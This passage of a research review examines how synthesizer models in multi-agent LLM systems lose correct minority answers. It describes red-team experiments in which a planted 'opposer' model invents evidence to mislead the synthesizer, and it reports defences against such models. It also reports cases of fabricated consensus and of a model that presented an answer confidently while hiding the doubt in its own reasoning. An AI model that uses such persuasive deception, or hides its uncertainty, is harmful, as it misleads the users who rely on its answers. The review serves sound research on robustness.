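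Weak checking is also common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents using newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. A pass rate would not reveal the incorrect checks in successful runs.

One of Cemri and colleagues' repairs bears directly on final authorship. They changed ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, so that work ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when a maximum number of rounds was reached. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% (eight tasks) to 40.6% (thirteen). On an easier coding benchmark, it rose from 89.6% to 91.5%. Forcing a system to address its reviewers' objections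 can therefore help, although the larger gain rests on only five more tasks.

### Why an average score can't reveal a dropped objection

Benchmarks score only the final answer, using a rubric or a test, so the score doesn't show whether the synthesizer discarded a correct warning from a proposer or never received one.

Gains elsewhere in the answer can also hide the loss. If a rubric has 39 equally weighted criteria, each is worth about 2.6 points. A synthesizer that drops one correct point from its best input and adds four from another reply gains about 7.7 points overall. That is more than Opus 4.8 gained by merging its own replies, so a gain of that size could occur even if every answer omitted a correct point. DRACO's weights vary, and a serious warning may count for more, but only if the rubric includes it.

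Averaging over tasks hides even more. If a synthesizer omits one such point in every tenth answer, the benchmark average falls by about 0.25 points. OpenRouter's May test had larger changes than that in both directions, but its overall score moved by only 0.1.

Reading the final answer more carefully doesn't solve the problem. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, judge models given both the final response and the correct answer could still disagree about the type of failure. Users have even less information, because they don't have the correct answer. Harvard D3, a research institute, observes in a commentary on DRACO that AI is best at producing polished, well-structured text, which is also where non-specialists have the most trouble finding errors.

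### Correct minorities in medical systems

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the steps before the final answer. They tested six medical systems in which models play specialists discussing a case, covering 14,400 combinations of benchmark question, system and model. A separate model read each discussion as it happened and looked for ten kinds of failure, without intervening.

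In 5.11% of all audited cases, an agent gave the correct answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one. The audited cases include those with no correct minority, so the risk to a correct minority is higher than 5.11%. The rate was 3.75% at the first synthesis step and between 17% and 19% at synthesis and decision steps in the second and third rounds. Cases that go to further rounds are probably harder, so the extra discussion may not have caused the increase.

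In one case, a model in the role of radiologist correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two other models read them as normal, and the synthesizer adopted their reading. In another, three specialist models chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The synthesizer described the conflict as a difference in terminology. The final text therefore falsely reported that the specialists agreed on the reasons as well as the answer, which is a form of fabricated consensus.

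The auditing model also makes mistakes. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures it flagged, across all ten types, and rejected 48. They also found six failures among 200 cases it had passed. Because it passed far more cases than it flagged, the true rate of lost minorities could be somewhat lower or higher than 5.11%.

Similar failures occur outside medicine. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

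All of these cases come from experiments, and none of these studies or company reports documents an incident in 2026 in which a merged answer hid a correct warning from a real user. That is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because they would be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and a user who sees only the merged answer doesn't know that a proposer gave a warning. If the firm signed the contract and lost its designs, it could trace the loss to the synthesizer only if someone had kept C's reply.

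## Experiments that plant a wrong answer among the inputs

Researchers can measure a synthesizer's mistakes more directly by choosing its inputs than by using benchmarks or logs, where nobody controlled which proposers were right. They give it mostly correct replies, add a wrong one and count how often the final answer changes. If two of three replies are right, any wrong final answer goes against a correct majority.

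### A reading test with seven models

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. They used a Mixture-of-Agents system with seven models in three layers. Three models write replies, three more read those replies and write their own, and the synthesizer reads only the second set and writes the final answer.

The task used 500 questions labelled "hard" from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on stories and other texts of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) each. The six proposers could read the passage. The researchers also gave the honest proposers the right answer and asked them to guide the synthesizer toward it with hints and explanations, without naming it. The synthesizer received the question, the four options and three arguments, but not the passage. Llama 3.1 70B chose the right option 46.2% of the time with no arguments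 and 97.4% of the time with three honest ones. Random guessing would score 25%.

Wolf and colleagues tested two kinds of misleading model. A *promoter* has the same instructions as an honest model, but a wrong option is marked as correct, so it argues for that option. An *opposer* also argues against the right option and doesn't have to stick to the passage. The table shows the results of replacing an honest model in the second layer with a promoter or an opposer. In the "split" rows, each proposer saw a different excerpt of the passage.

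| Synthesizer | Passage | All honest | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Full | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Split | 97.2% | 93.2% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Split | 97.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |

The paper's best-known result is worse than any of these. With the passage split and Mixtral as the synthesizer, one opposer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Mixtral scored 37.9% with no arguments, so this was not much better. It chose the opposer's answer on about half of the questions. (The paper's introduction gives a starting accuracy of 97.2% and a loss of 53 points.) A vote among the three second-layer models would have been right every time, because two of them always had the right answer.

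That result combines several conditions that each made the opposer more effective. With full passages and the 70B synthesizer, accuracy with one opposer was 87.8%. Splitting the passage lowered it to 80.2%. It fell to 68.5% when the opposer no longer saw the first layer's replies, and to 44.3% when Mixtral replaced Llama as the synthesizer. A developer who gives every proposer the full document and uses a stronger synthesizer can therefore expect a loss closer to ten points than to fifty.

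Hiding the first layer's replies mattered because misleading models did less damage after reading honest replies. With full passages, accuracy was 64.2% when three opposers in the second layer read honest first-layer replies, but only 9.0% when they didn't. An extra layer of synthesis also doesn't reliably filter out misleading text. When the three opposers were in the first layer and three honest models that had the right answer rewrote their work, the 70B synthesizer scored only 23.2%.

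### Persuasion or no means to check

A synthesizer that can't read the passage can't check arguments about it, so it could make some of these errors even if it weighed the arguments sensibly. Comparing the two kinds of misleading model helps separate this problem from persuasion. In the harshest setting, Mixtral scored 70.2% with one promoter and 44.3% with one opposer. It couldn't check either against the passage, so the 26-point difference must come from what the opposer wrote, including its attack on the right answer and any support it invented.

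An ordinary mistake by a proposer is more like a promoter's argument, since the proposer argues for the answer it reached. One promoter lowered the 70B synthesizer's score by only one point when every proposer had the full passage. B's misreading of the notice period in the firm's contract review would be such a mistake. If the program leaves the contract out of the synthesizer's prompt, the synthesizer can only compare B's claim with those of A and C. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a synthesizer that could read the passage, so their experiment can't show how many of the losses that access would prevent.

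Their other task gives some indication, because there the synthesizer could draw on its own knowledge. They ran the same seven-model layout on the 805 general requests in AlpacaEval 2.0, with one misleading model that argued against the other replies and could invent evidence. With a 70B synthesizer, the system's length-adjusted win rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9%. The synthesizer scored 38.1% alone, so the misleading model cancelled the whole benefit of the panel, even though the synthesizer had the standard Mixture-of-Agents instruction, which warns that some replies may be wrong.

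In one example, a user asked what soil suits a cactus. Two replies correctly recommended a mix that drains well, while the misleading reply cited invented studies in favour of clay and silt. The final answer called the question "a topic of ongoing debate", attributed the clay advice to "recent research" and proposed a compromise. Llama 3.1 70B had the knowledge to do better, since it had written one of the two correct replies itself. Voting or selection couldn't have produced this compromise, because none of the proposers recommended it. Checking the support rate wouldn't catch the error, because one of the inputs does back the claim about clay.

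The synthesizer did better on simple arithmetic. When asked how many of twelve eggs remain after someone drops two and eats five, it answered five, although the misleading reply gave 5.8. But its final text mentioned an invented study on dropped eggs as if it were real.

### What a larger synthesizer changed

On the reading test, one opposer lowered the 8B synthesizer's score by 26.4 points, the 70B version's by 9.6 and the 405B version's by 7.2. The drop shrank mostly between 8B and 70B. With three opposers among the six proposers, two in the first layer and one in the second, all three synthesizers scored lower than they did with no arguments. The 405B model scored 43.0%, compared with 45.9% on its own.

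Using a larger synthesizer helped less on AlpacaEval. With Mixtral as the misleading model, the win rate fell by 6.2 points for the 8B synthesizer and by 4.5 for both the 70B and 405B synthesizers, although larger synthesizers wrote better answers overall. The misleading model's ability also mattered. Turning an honest Llama 405B proposer into a misleading one lowered the win rate by 11.3 points, compared with 4.5 for Mixtral and 7.0 for Llama 8B.

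All of these models date from 2024. The results show that one bad input can lead a synthesizer to a wrong answer even when most of its inputs are correct, but the rates may be very different for current models.

### Removing the misleading model

Wolf and colleagues also repeated the split-passage test without the misleading model. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, even though removing that model also removed the excerpt that only it had received. The largest gain, from 44.3% to 89.4%, was with Mixtral and an opposer.

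Losing the excerpt did little harm because the two honest models left in the second layer already had the right answer. They could still support it from their own excerpts, with no opposing argument. In a real panel, the proposers have to find the answer themselves, so removing one could lose something the others missed. The experiment shows that a bad argument can do more harm than a missing source, but a developer would have to know which argument is bad before removing it.

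The four defences in the paper try to identify it without knowing the right answer. The paper's title refers to the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated lotteries with votes to limit the influence of any one family. Two of the defences follow the same idea by leaving out some of the inputs and combining the results. Wolf and colleagues tested all four in the harshest setting:

| Defence | What the program does | Synthesizer calls | Accuracy |
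|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes on all three inputs | 1 | 44% |
| Dropout & Vote | Gets an answer from every possible subset of the inputs and takes the most common one | 7 | 61% |
| Dropout & Cluster | Sorts those seven answers into two groups by similarity and gives the synthesizer only the larger group | 8 | 80% |
| Cluster & Filter | Sorts the three inputs into two groups and drops the smaller group | 1 | 82% |
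| Cluster & Prompt | Passes on all three inputs and tells the synthesizer how they were grouped | 1 | 55% |

The program sorts the texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Dropout & Vote works because three of the seven subsets leave out the misleading model. If those three always give the right answer, the vote needs only one more. Suppose the misleading model always wins when it is the only input, and wins with probability $p$ in each of the other three subsets that include it. If those outcomes are independent, then

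$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - p^3.$$

Mixtral answered 55.7% of questions wrongly without a defence. Using that rate as $p$ gives an accuracy of about 83%, well above the 61% that the defence achieved. The outcomes aren't independent, since the same misleading argument appears each time, and two of the subsets include only one honest argument alongside it instead of two.

The last two defences use the same grouping, but removing the outlier gave 82%, while pointing it out to the synthesizer gave 55%. Mixtral still followed many of the misleading arguments even when the prompt showed that they differed from the others. On AlpacaEval, where the program can't take a simple vote, Cluster & Filter and Dropout & Cluster both restored the win rate to about 50%.

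The main objection to the filter is that it removes unusual replies, whether or not they are wrong. Wolf and colleagues' analysis of the dropout defence assumes that fewer than half of the models mislead, and in every test of the defences only one did. When only a minority of the models are right, the filter would discard the right answer. In the contract review, it would probably drop C's reply, including its warning about clause 14. A synthesizer that never sees a lone correct answer can rescue it only by working it out independently, and without rescues it can't beat a vote. Sorting three different texts into two groups always leaves one by itself, so the filter drops a reply even when all three are right.

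### Four scouts, one of whom lies

A more recent experiment tested current models and gave them a way to detect the bad source. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), a model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted "scouts" that each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. The scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report, but the instructions don't warn the model that a source may be unreliable.

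Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One always averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, stayed near 85%, while that of its mid-sized Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score, and their ranking was the same in all four scenarios.

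Unlike the synthesizer in the reading test, these models could check what they were told, so the weaker models' errors came partly from failing to check. Because the scouts reported facts instead of making arguments, the test measures whether a model notices contradictions, not whether it resists persuasion. The model also makes several decisions during the test, so it can learn which scouts lie. A synthesizer that handles one question at a time has no record of its sources' past reliability unless the program keeps one.

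Making a synthesizer more suspicious can also lead it to reject correct information. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups had to accept a fact that only one member knew, and most models did badly. Anthropic concludes that simply making models more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. A model that distrusts any source that disagrees with the rest will reject more false answers, but it will also dismiss C's warning about clause 14.

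### Stated confidence and authority

A planted argument differs from the honest ones in many ways, so these experiments can't show which feature influenced the synthesizer. Other researchers have kept the content the same and changed one feature at a time. Most tested models as judges that choose between texts or score them. A synthesizer also writes the final answer, so the effects measured in judges may differ in size.

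*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers sound more confident, and with ordinary prompting the judges became about 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose it. One alternative prompting method reduced the shift to 2 points or less, while another raised it to between 8 and 14. A developer may therefore be able to remove much of the effect by changing the instructions.

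*Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) tested judges that can inspect the record of another agent's work. Notes asserting a specific fault in the work influenced the judges much more than notes with instructions to check for it. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier model judge. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. The paper suggests that the judges may have been harder to mislead on one benchmark because its records included passing tests. That fits the egg example, where the synthesizer could do the sum itself.

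Following confidence can be reasonable. In the experiments of *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), confident agents had more influence on the group, but they were also more often competent. However, a model's stated confidence may carry almost no information. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It gave at least 85 for almost every answer, and the ratings correlated at only 0.03 with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Weighting votes by these ratings gave essentially the same results as an unweighted vote.

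### Length and position

Model judges used to be well known for favoring longer answers, but this bias now depends heavily on the model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred answers padded with filler by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When an answer was longer because it was complete, every judge usually preferred it.

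*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on newer judges in October. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 language model changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. GPT-4o, which is two years older, changed 8.7, so newer models haven't become less biased overall. Padding had little effect on most judges, while appeals to authority changed many more verdicts. These counts include changes in either direction, so an appeal to authority can also hurt the answer that contains it.

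The order of two texts can strongly affect which one a judge chooses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. The preferred position also differs between models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between two neutral tool descriptions. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude did so in 21%. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave the models no other reason to prefer one.

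The effect looks smaller when a model combines several texts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, gave a synthesizer the replies of the same five proposers in different orders. Putting the most accurate proposers last instead of first raised accuracy by 2.4 points on competition mathematics, 1.4 on causal reasoning and 2.1 on a broad knowledge test. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested much longer inputs and found no consistent effect of order when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized 500 or 1,000 public comments.

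Zhang and colleagues also told the synthesizer how accurate each proposer was. With the replies in random order, this raised accuracy from 40.1% to 44.8% on the knowledge test and from 49.8% to 53.8% on mathematics, but lowered it from 79.8% to 77.4% on causal reasoning. In theory, information about which proposers are stronger should help, but this synthesizer didn't always use it well.

### The author of the reply

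A synthesizer that is also a proposer may favour its own draft, as the one in Wang and colleagues' "Smooth" example seemed to do. Controlled tests of labels suggest that the opposite problem is more common, at least in debates between small models. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, who also wrote *Debate or Vote*, studied what a model does after it disagrees with one peer. They measured how often it switches to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it keeps its own (obstinacy). In their theory, the difference between the two is

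$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{A}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{self}}$ are the model's prior belief in the two answers, $w_{\text{peer}}$ and $w_{\text{self}}$ are the extra weights it gives each because of the label, and $A$ is the total weight over all possible answers. Removing the labels makes the two $w$ terms equal. If both debaters are copies of the same model, the remaining difference should average to zero.

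On a general knowledge test, the difference for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 without them, so nearly all of its deference to the peer came from the label. Most of the other small models also deferred too much, though Mistral-7B held on to its own answers on school mathematics. These tests don't rule out the self-preference in the "Smooth" example, where a model may favour its own draft, even unlabelled, because the wording is familiar.

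A synthesizer that defers too much to its inputs can be less accurate than one that ignores them. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a central model judged 448 fact-checked claims with reports from six peers. GPT-4o was right 77% of the time when it relied only on its own judgment, but 71% when it read the peers' reports and decided freely. Its accuracy was highest, at 82%, when a formula combined the judgments and gave its own the weight of three equally confident peers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. All three models are old, and the peers were less accurate than the central model, which made deference especially harmful.

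Models are also more likely to adopt a wrong answer from peers labeled as members of their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers and changed only the description of those peers. The groups were AI or human, the same or another model family, or "blue" and "green". Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers were described as belonging to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were described as belonging to another.

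The model-family labels are the most relevant to a panel of models from several companies. A wrong majority swayed the models 6.9% of the time when it came from another family and 16.4% when it came from their own, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Current synthesizers usually reason before they write, so they may be less sensitive to labels than these figures suggest.

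Recent models can fail to use the better of two replies. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a security benchmark that included GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. A safer reply was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Hiding the proposers' names from the synthesizer is an easy precaution, and the program can restore the names afterwards for the user. The modified copy of Karpathy's LLM Council code hides them from the reviewers but not from the chairman.

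## Tests in which only a minority of the inputs is right

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a synthesizer gives the right answer when most of its inputs are wrong. Some researchers have therefore scored cases in which most inputs are right separately from cases in which only a minority is, and others have built tasks designed so that the group's first impression is wrong.

### Judging the point where two solutions part

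Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, replaced the final vote with AgentAuditor. This system looks for the step where the agents' solutions diverge and judges the evidence there.

A program first splits each solution into short steps, such as one calculation or one claim, and then adds the solutions to a tree, one step at a time. Suppose it has reached node $u$ and the next step is $s$. It compares $s$ with the steps $C(u)$ that already follow $u$ and finds the most similar one:

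$$v^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{v \in C(u)} \cos(h(s), \mu_v)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the list of numbers that an embedding model produces for $s$, and $\mu_v$ is a running average for the steps already merged into $v$. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the program merges $s$ into $v^*$; otherwise $s$ starts a new branch. Solutions that proceed in the same way share a path, so ten copies of one argument take up one branch.

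At each fork, a language model called the auditor receives the steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the arithmetic and facts, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the branch respects the conditions of the problem. It then picks a branch and gives a confidence score. If the score is low, the program keeps several branches open and has the auditor compare the complete solutions at the end. This method is a form of selection, because the final answer is the one the winning branch reached.

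In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has twelve slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each, or six in total. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted a seventh eater, Kate. The auditor rejected each wrong solution at the step where it went wrong and kept the third agent's answer. Both wrong solutions were fluent and followed the same general plan as the right one, which makes such mistakes easy to miss in a full reading.

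The prompt gives the auditor the number of agents behind each branch, but instructs it to judge the reasoning, "not popularity". Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on questions that the majority had got wrong. For each question, they found the first fork between the right answer and the majority's answer and trained the model to prefer the right branch.

They compared AgentAuditor with two other uses of a language model. A general judge reads all the solutions in full and picks one. A "solver" works out the problem again from scratch. The solver's average input was almost as long as the judge's, which suggests that the solver also reads the agents' solutions. If so, it is the closest of the three to a synthesizer. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AMC, a harder mathematics competition.

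| Cases | Vote | General judge | Solver | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
| GSM8K, only a minority right | 0% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| AMC, only a minority right | 0% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but its percentages limit the possible counts. The smallest counts that fit the GSM8K results for AgentAuditor and the solver are 147 cases in which the majority was right and 101 in which a minority was right. With those counts, AgentAuditor gained 66 right answers that a majority vote would have missed and lost 4 that the vote would have got right. The solver gained 35 and lost 34, so it was about as accurate as the vote.

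Most of the AMC figures are consistent with a test of only 12 majority-correct and 11 minority-correct cases. If so, AgentAuditor rescued 9 of the 11 minority-correct cases and lost 1 of the 12 majority-correct ones, while the judge rescued 8 and lost 2. AgentAuditor's 81.82% rescue rate is therefore weak evidence that it is better than an ordinary judge, since the judge would have matched it by rescuing one more answer.

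Two of the low figures may be misprints. The solver's 3.64% on AMC doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 11, but 63.64% would be 7 cases. The judge's 6.70% on GSM8K doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 101 either. It also conflicts with the paper's abstract, which reports that AgentAuditor gains up to 5 points over a vote and up to 3 over a judge. A judge that got a tenth of the cases with a correct majority wrong, and so few of the cases with a correct minority right, would have scored below the vote. AgentAuditor's lead over the judge would then have been larger than its lead over the vote.

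### Rescues and losses on factual questions

A later test in the same paper gives a clearer comparison with the judge. Three agents answered questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts from supplied texts, and TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. On each test there were about 287 questions that the vote got wrong although at least one agent was right. The published percentages imply the following counts:

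| Test | Method | Right answers rescued | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (2,417 questions) | General judge | 147 | 131 |
| | AgentAuditor | 186 | 80 |
| TriviaQA (3,000 questions) | General judge | 152 | 192 |
| | AgentAuditor | 137 | 32 |

On TriviaQA, the judge recovered more correct minority answers than AgentAuditor did, but it overturned so many correct majority answers that its accuracy was 58.5%, below the vote's 59.9%. AgentAuditor reached 63.4%.

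Some of AgentAuditor's advantage came from training. An untrained version that relied on the prompt alone scored 60.9% on TriviaQA, still slightly better than the vote. Shuffling the branches changed the trained auditor's accuracy by less than one point on either test, although it reversed 11.9% of individual decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA.

These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the stronger ones benefited less. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor improved on a vote among agents by 3.3 to 4.1 points when the agents used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points when they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, because the vote was already right more than 92% of the time.

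The method also depends on solutions that lead step by step to a single answer. If the firm's three contract reviews went into such a tree, C's branch might split off at clause 14, and the auditor might well choose it. But the system would then return only C's review, without A's pricing advice or B's delivery terms.

### Training a synthesizer on right and wrong majorities

AgentAuditor can't help when every agent is wrong, as happened in 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. A synthesizer can at least try to write a new answer, and Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one to do so in *The Majority is not always right*.

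Zhao and colleagues based their synthesizer, AggLM, on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. It reads a problem and eight attempted solutions, is told that any, all or none of them may be correct, and writes a final solution. The training set came from about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The original Qwen model attempted each problem 128 times, and the researchers divided each problem's attempts into sixteen sets of eight.

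They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known correct answer and 0 if it didn't, whether or not it agreed with the majority.

The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues call a set "hard" if its most common answer is wrong and "easy" otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows accuracy on two high-school competitions, AIME25 and HMMT24:

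| Easy sets for every 100 hard ones | AIME25 | HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| 50 (the version they adopted) | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 270 (all the easy sets) | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| No training | 44.9% | 29.5% |

If training includes all the easy sets, in which the majority is right, the model gets too little practice at finding a correct minority answer. Training only on hard sets rarely earns the model a reward, so it has little to learn from. It may also learn to reject majority answers in general, since every majority it sees is wrong. On HMMT24, training only on hard sets made the model less accurate than it was without training.

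AggLM's best-known result is a rise on AIME25 from 35.7% for a single attempt to 50.0%, but a vote among the eight attempts scored 45.9%. Before training, the same small model scored 44.9% as a synthesizer, slightly worse than the vote. Training therefore added about five points and put the synthesizer four points ahead of the vote. At least one of the eight attempts was right 61.4% of the time, so AggLM still missed many correct answers it had been given.

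Zhao and colleagues tested whether the extra training on mathematics problems alone could explain the gain. When they trained the model to answer the same problems directly, its single-attempt score on AIME25 rose by only 1.5 points, to 37.2%.

The AggLM paper also sorts its results by how many of the eight attempts gave the most common answer. AggLM's lead over the vote was largest when few attempts agreed, and it roughly matched the vote when most did. A developer would want this pattern, but it doesn't show how often AggLM finds the right answer when the majority is wrong. The most common answer can still be right when the attempts are scattered, and the paper doesn't score the cases with a wrong majority separately. Its results therefore can't be compared with AgentAuditor's 65%.

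AggLM also beat a vote when a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the eight solutions. It scored 79.7% on AIME25, compared with 78.7% for the vote, and 53.0% on HMMT24, compared with 44.6%. Even the untrained 1.7B model scored 48.6% on HMMT24. In the earlier Self-MoA experiments, by contrast, a synthesizer that was weak at mathematics slightly lowered a specialist's score. A weak synthesizer can evidently help when it compares several attempts at a problem with one checkable answer, although each of these competitions has only 30 problems.

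In one example, all eight attempts were wrong, but AggLM found the right answer, 510. Its private reasoning went back and forth between 510 and 508, the answer from one of the attempts, and included the words "I'm not sure". The solution it then wrote for the user gave 510 without any sign of doubt, so a reader couldn't have known that none of the inputs supported it or that the model had nearly chosen another answer.

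This training needs an answer that a program can check. A contract review doesn't have one, so a developer would need some other way to reward a synthesizer for keeping C's warning.

### Writing a new answer or picking the best one

Zhao and colleagues also compared synthesis with selection. They had a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, score each attempt and return the one it scored highest. This reached 40.4% on AIME25, well below voting and further below AggLM. On weaker attempts, written without a reasoning stage, scoring reached 26.3% on AIME24, the previous year's competition, compared with 18.1% for voting and 30.0% for AggLM. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states that, in general, extra candidates improve the final answer only if they are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

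In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), synthesis disagreed with the majority vote on 5 to 7% of questions and was right in 82 to 86% of those cases, so it gained at least four right answers for every one it lost. It disagreed with the model's own pick of its best attempt on 7 to 10% of questions and was right in 70 to 82% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, synthesis was right even though every attempt was wrong.

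Synthesis looks better in these results than in the tests by Maryanskyy and colleagues. The grading differed, and because AggLM merges several attempts by one model, no proposer is much weaker than the rest.

For some tasks, simple code does as well as a synthesizer. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted relevant items from workplace messages five times and then merged its five lists. The merged list was no better than the union of the five, which a program can produce by keeping every item that appears at least once. A union can't drop an item that only one list contains, but it also keeps every false item. Shamay used one model and one person's messages, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

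### The hidden-profile test

In the experiments so far, at least one model has already reached the right answer. Sometimes no model can reach it alone because each has only part of the evidence. Psychologists study this situation in human groups with the *hidden-profile test*, which dates from 1985. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, while the facts that point to the right one are divided among the members. Members don't know that their information differs.

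*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this test into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a group of people. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but that there is also a driveway.

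Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No single fact is alarming enough to settle the matter, so an agent may see no reason to mention its own.

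Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 generated 200 more candidates, and they kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share. They then ran each task ten times on each of fifteen models.

After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best groups, at 67.1%, but they fell 31 points short of the model's own score with full information. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, 75 points. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone poorly predicted how well its groups would do.

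People find these tasks hard too. On the three handwritten tasks, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% with all the facts.

Li and colleagues used the same three tasks to test whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. When every agent had to state all its facts before the discussion began, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 96.7%, so the agents could evidently use the facts once someone had mentioned them. Accuracy rose only to 46.7% with instructions to share everything, to 49.2% with one agent instructed to argue against the others, and to 37.5% with all four agents adversarial.

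Another version added a "secretary", an agent that, after each round, summarized everything the others had disclosed. Accuracy was 10.0%, lower than without a secretary. The summaries couldn't add facts that no agent had mentioned, and they may have strengthened the agents' first impression. The secretary didn't make the final decision, so this isn't a direct test of a synthesizer, but a synthesizer that receives only the discussion also lacks any facts the agents left out.

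Discussion also helped larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. A developer who adds proposers to bring in more information may therefore find that the group shares less of it.

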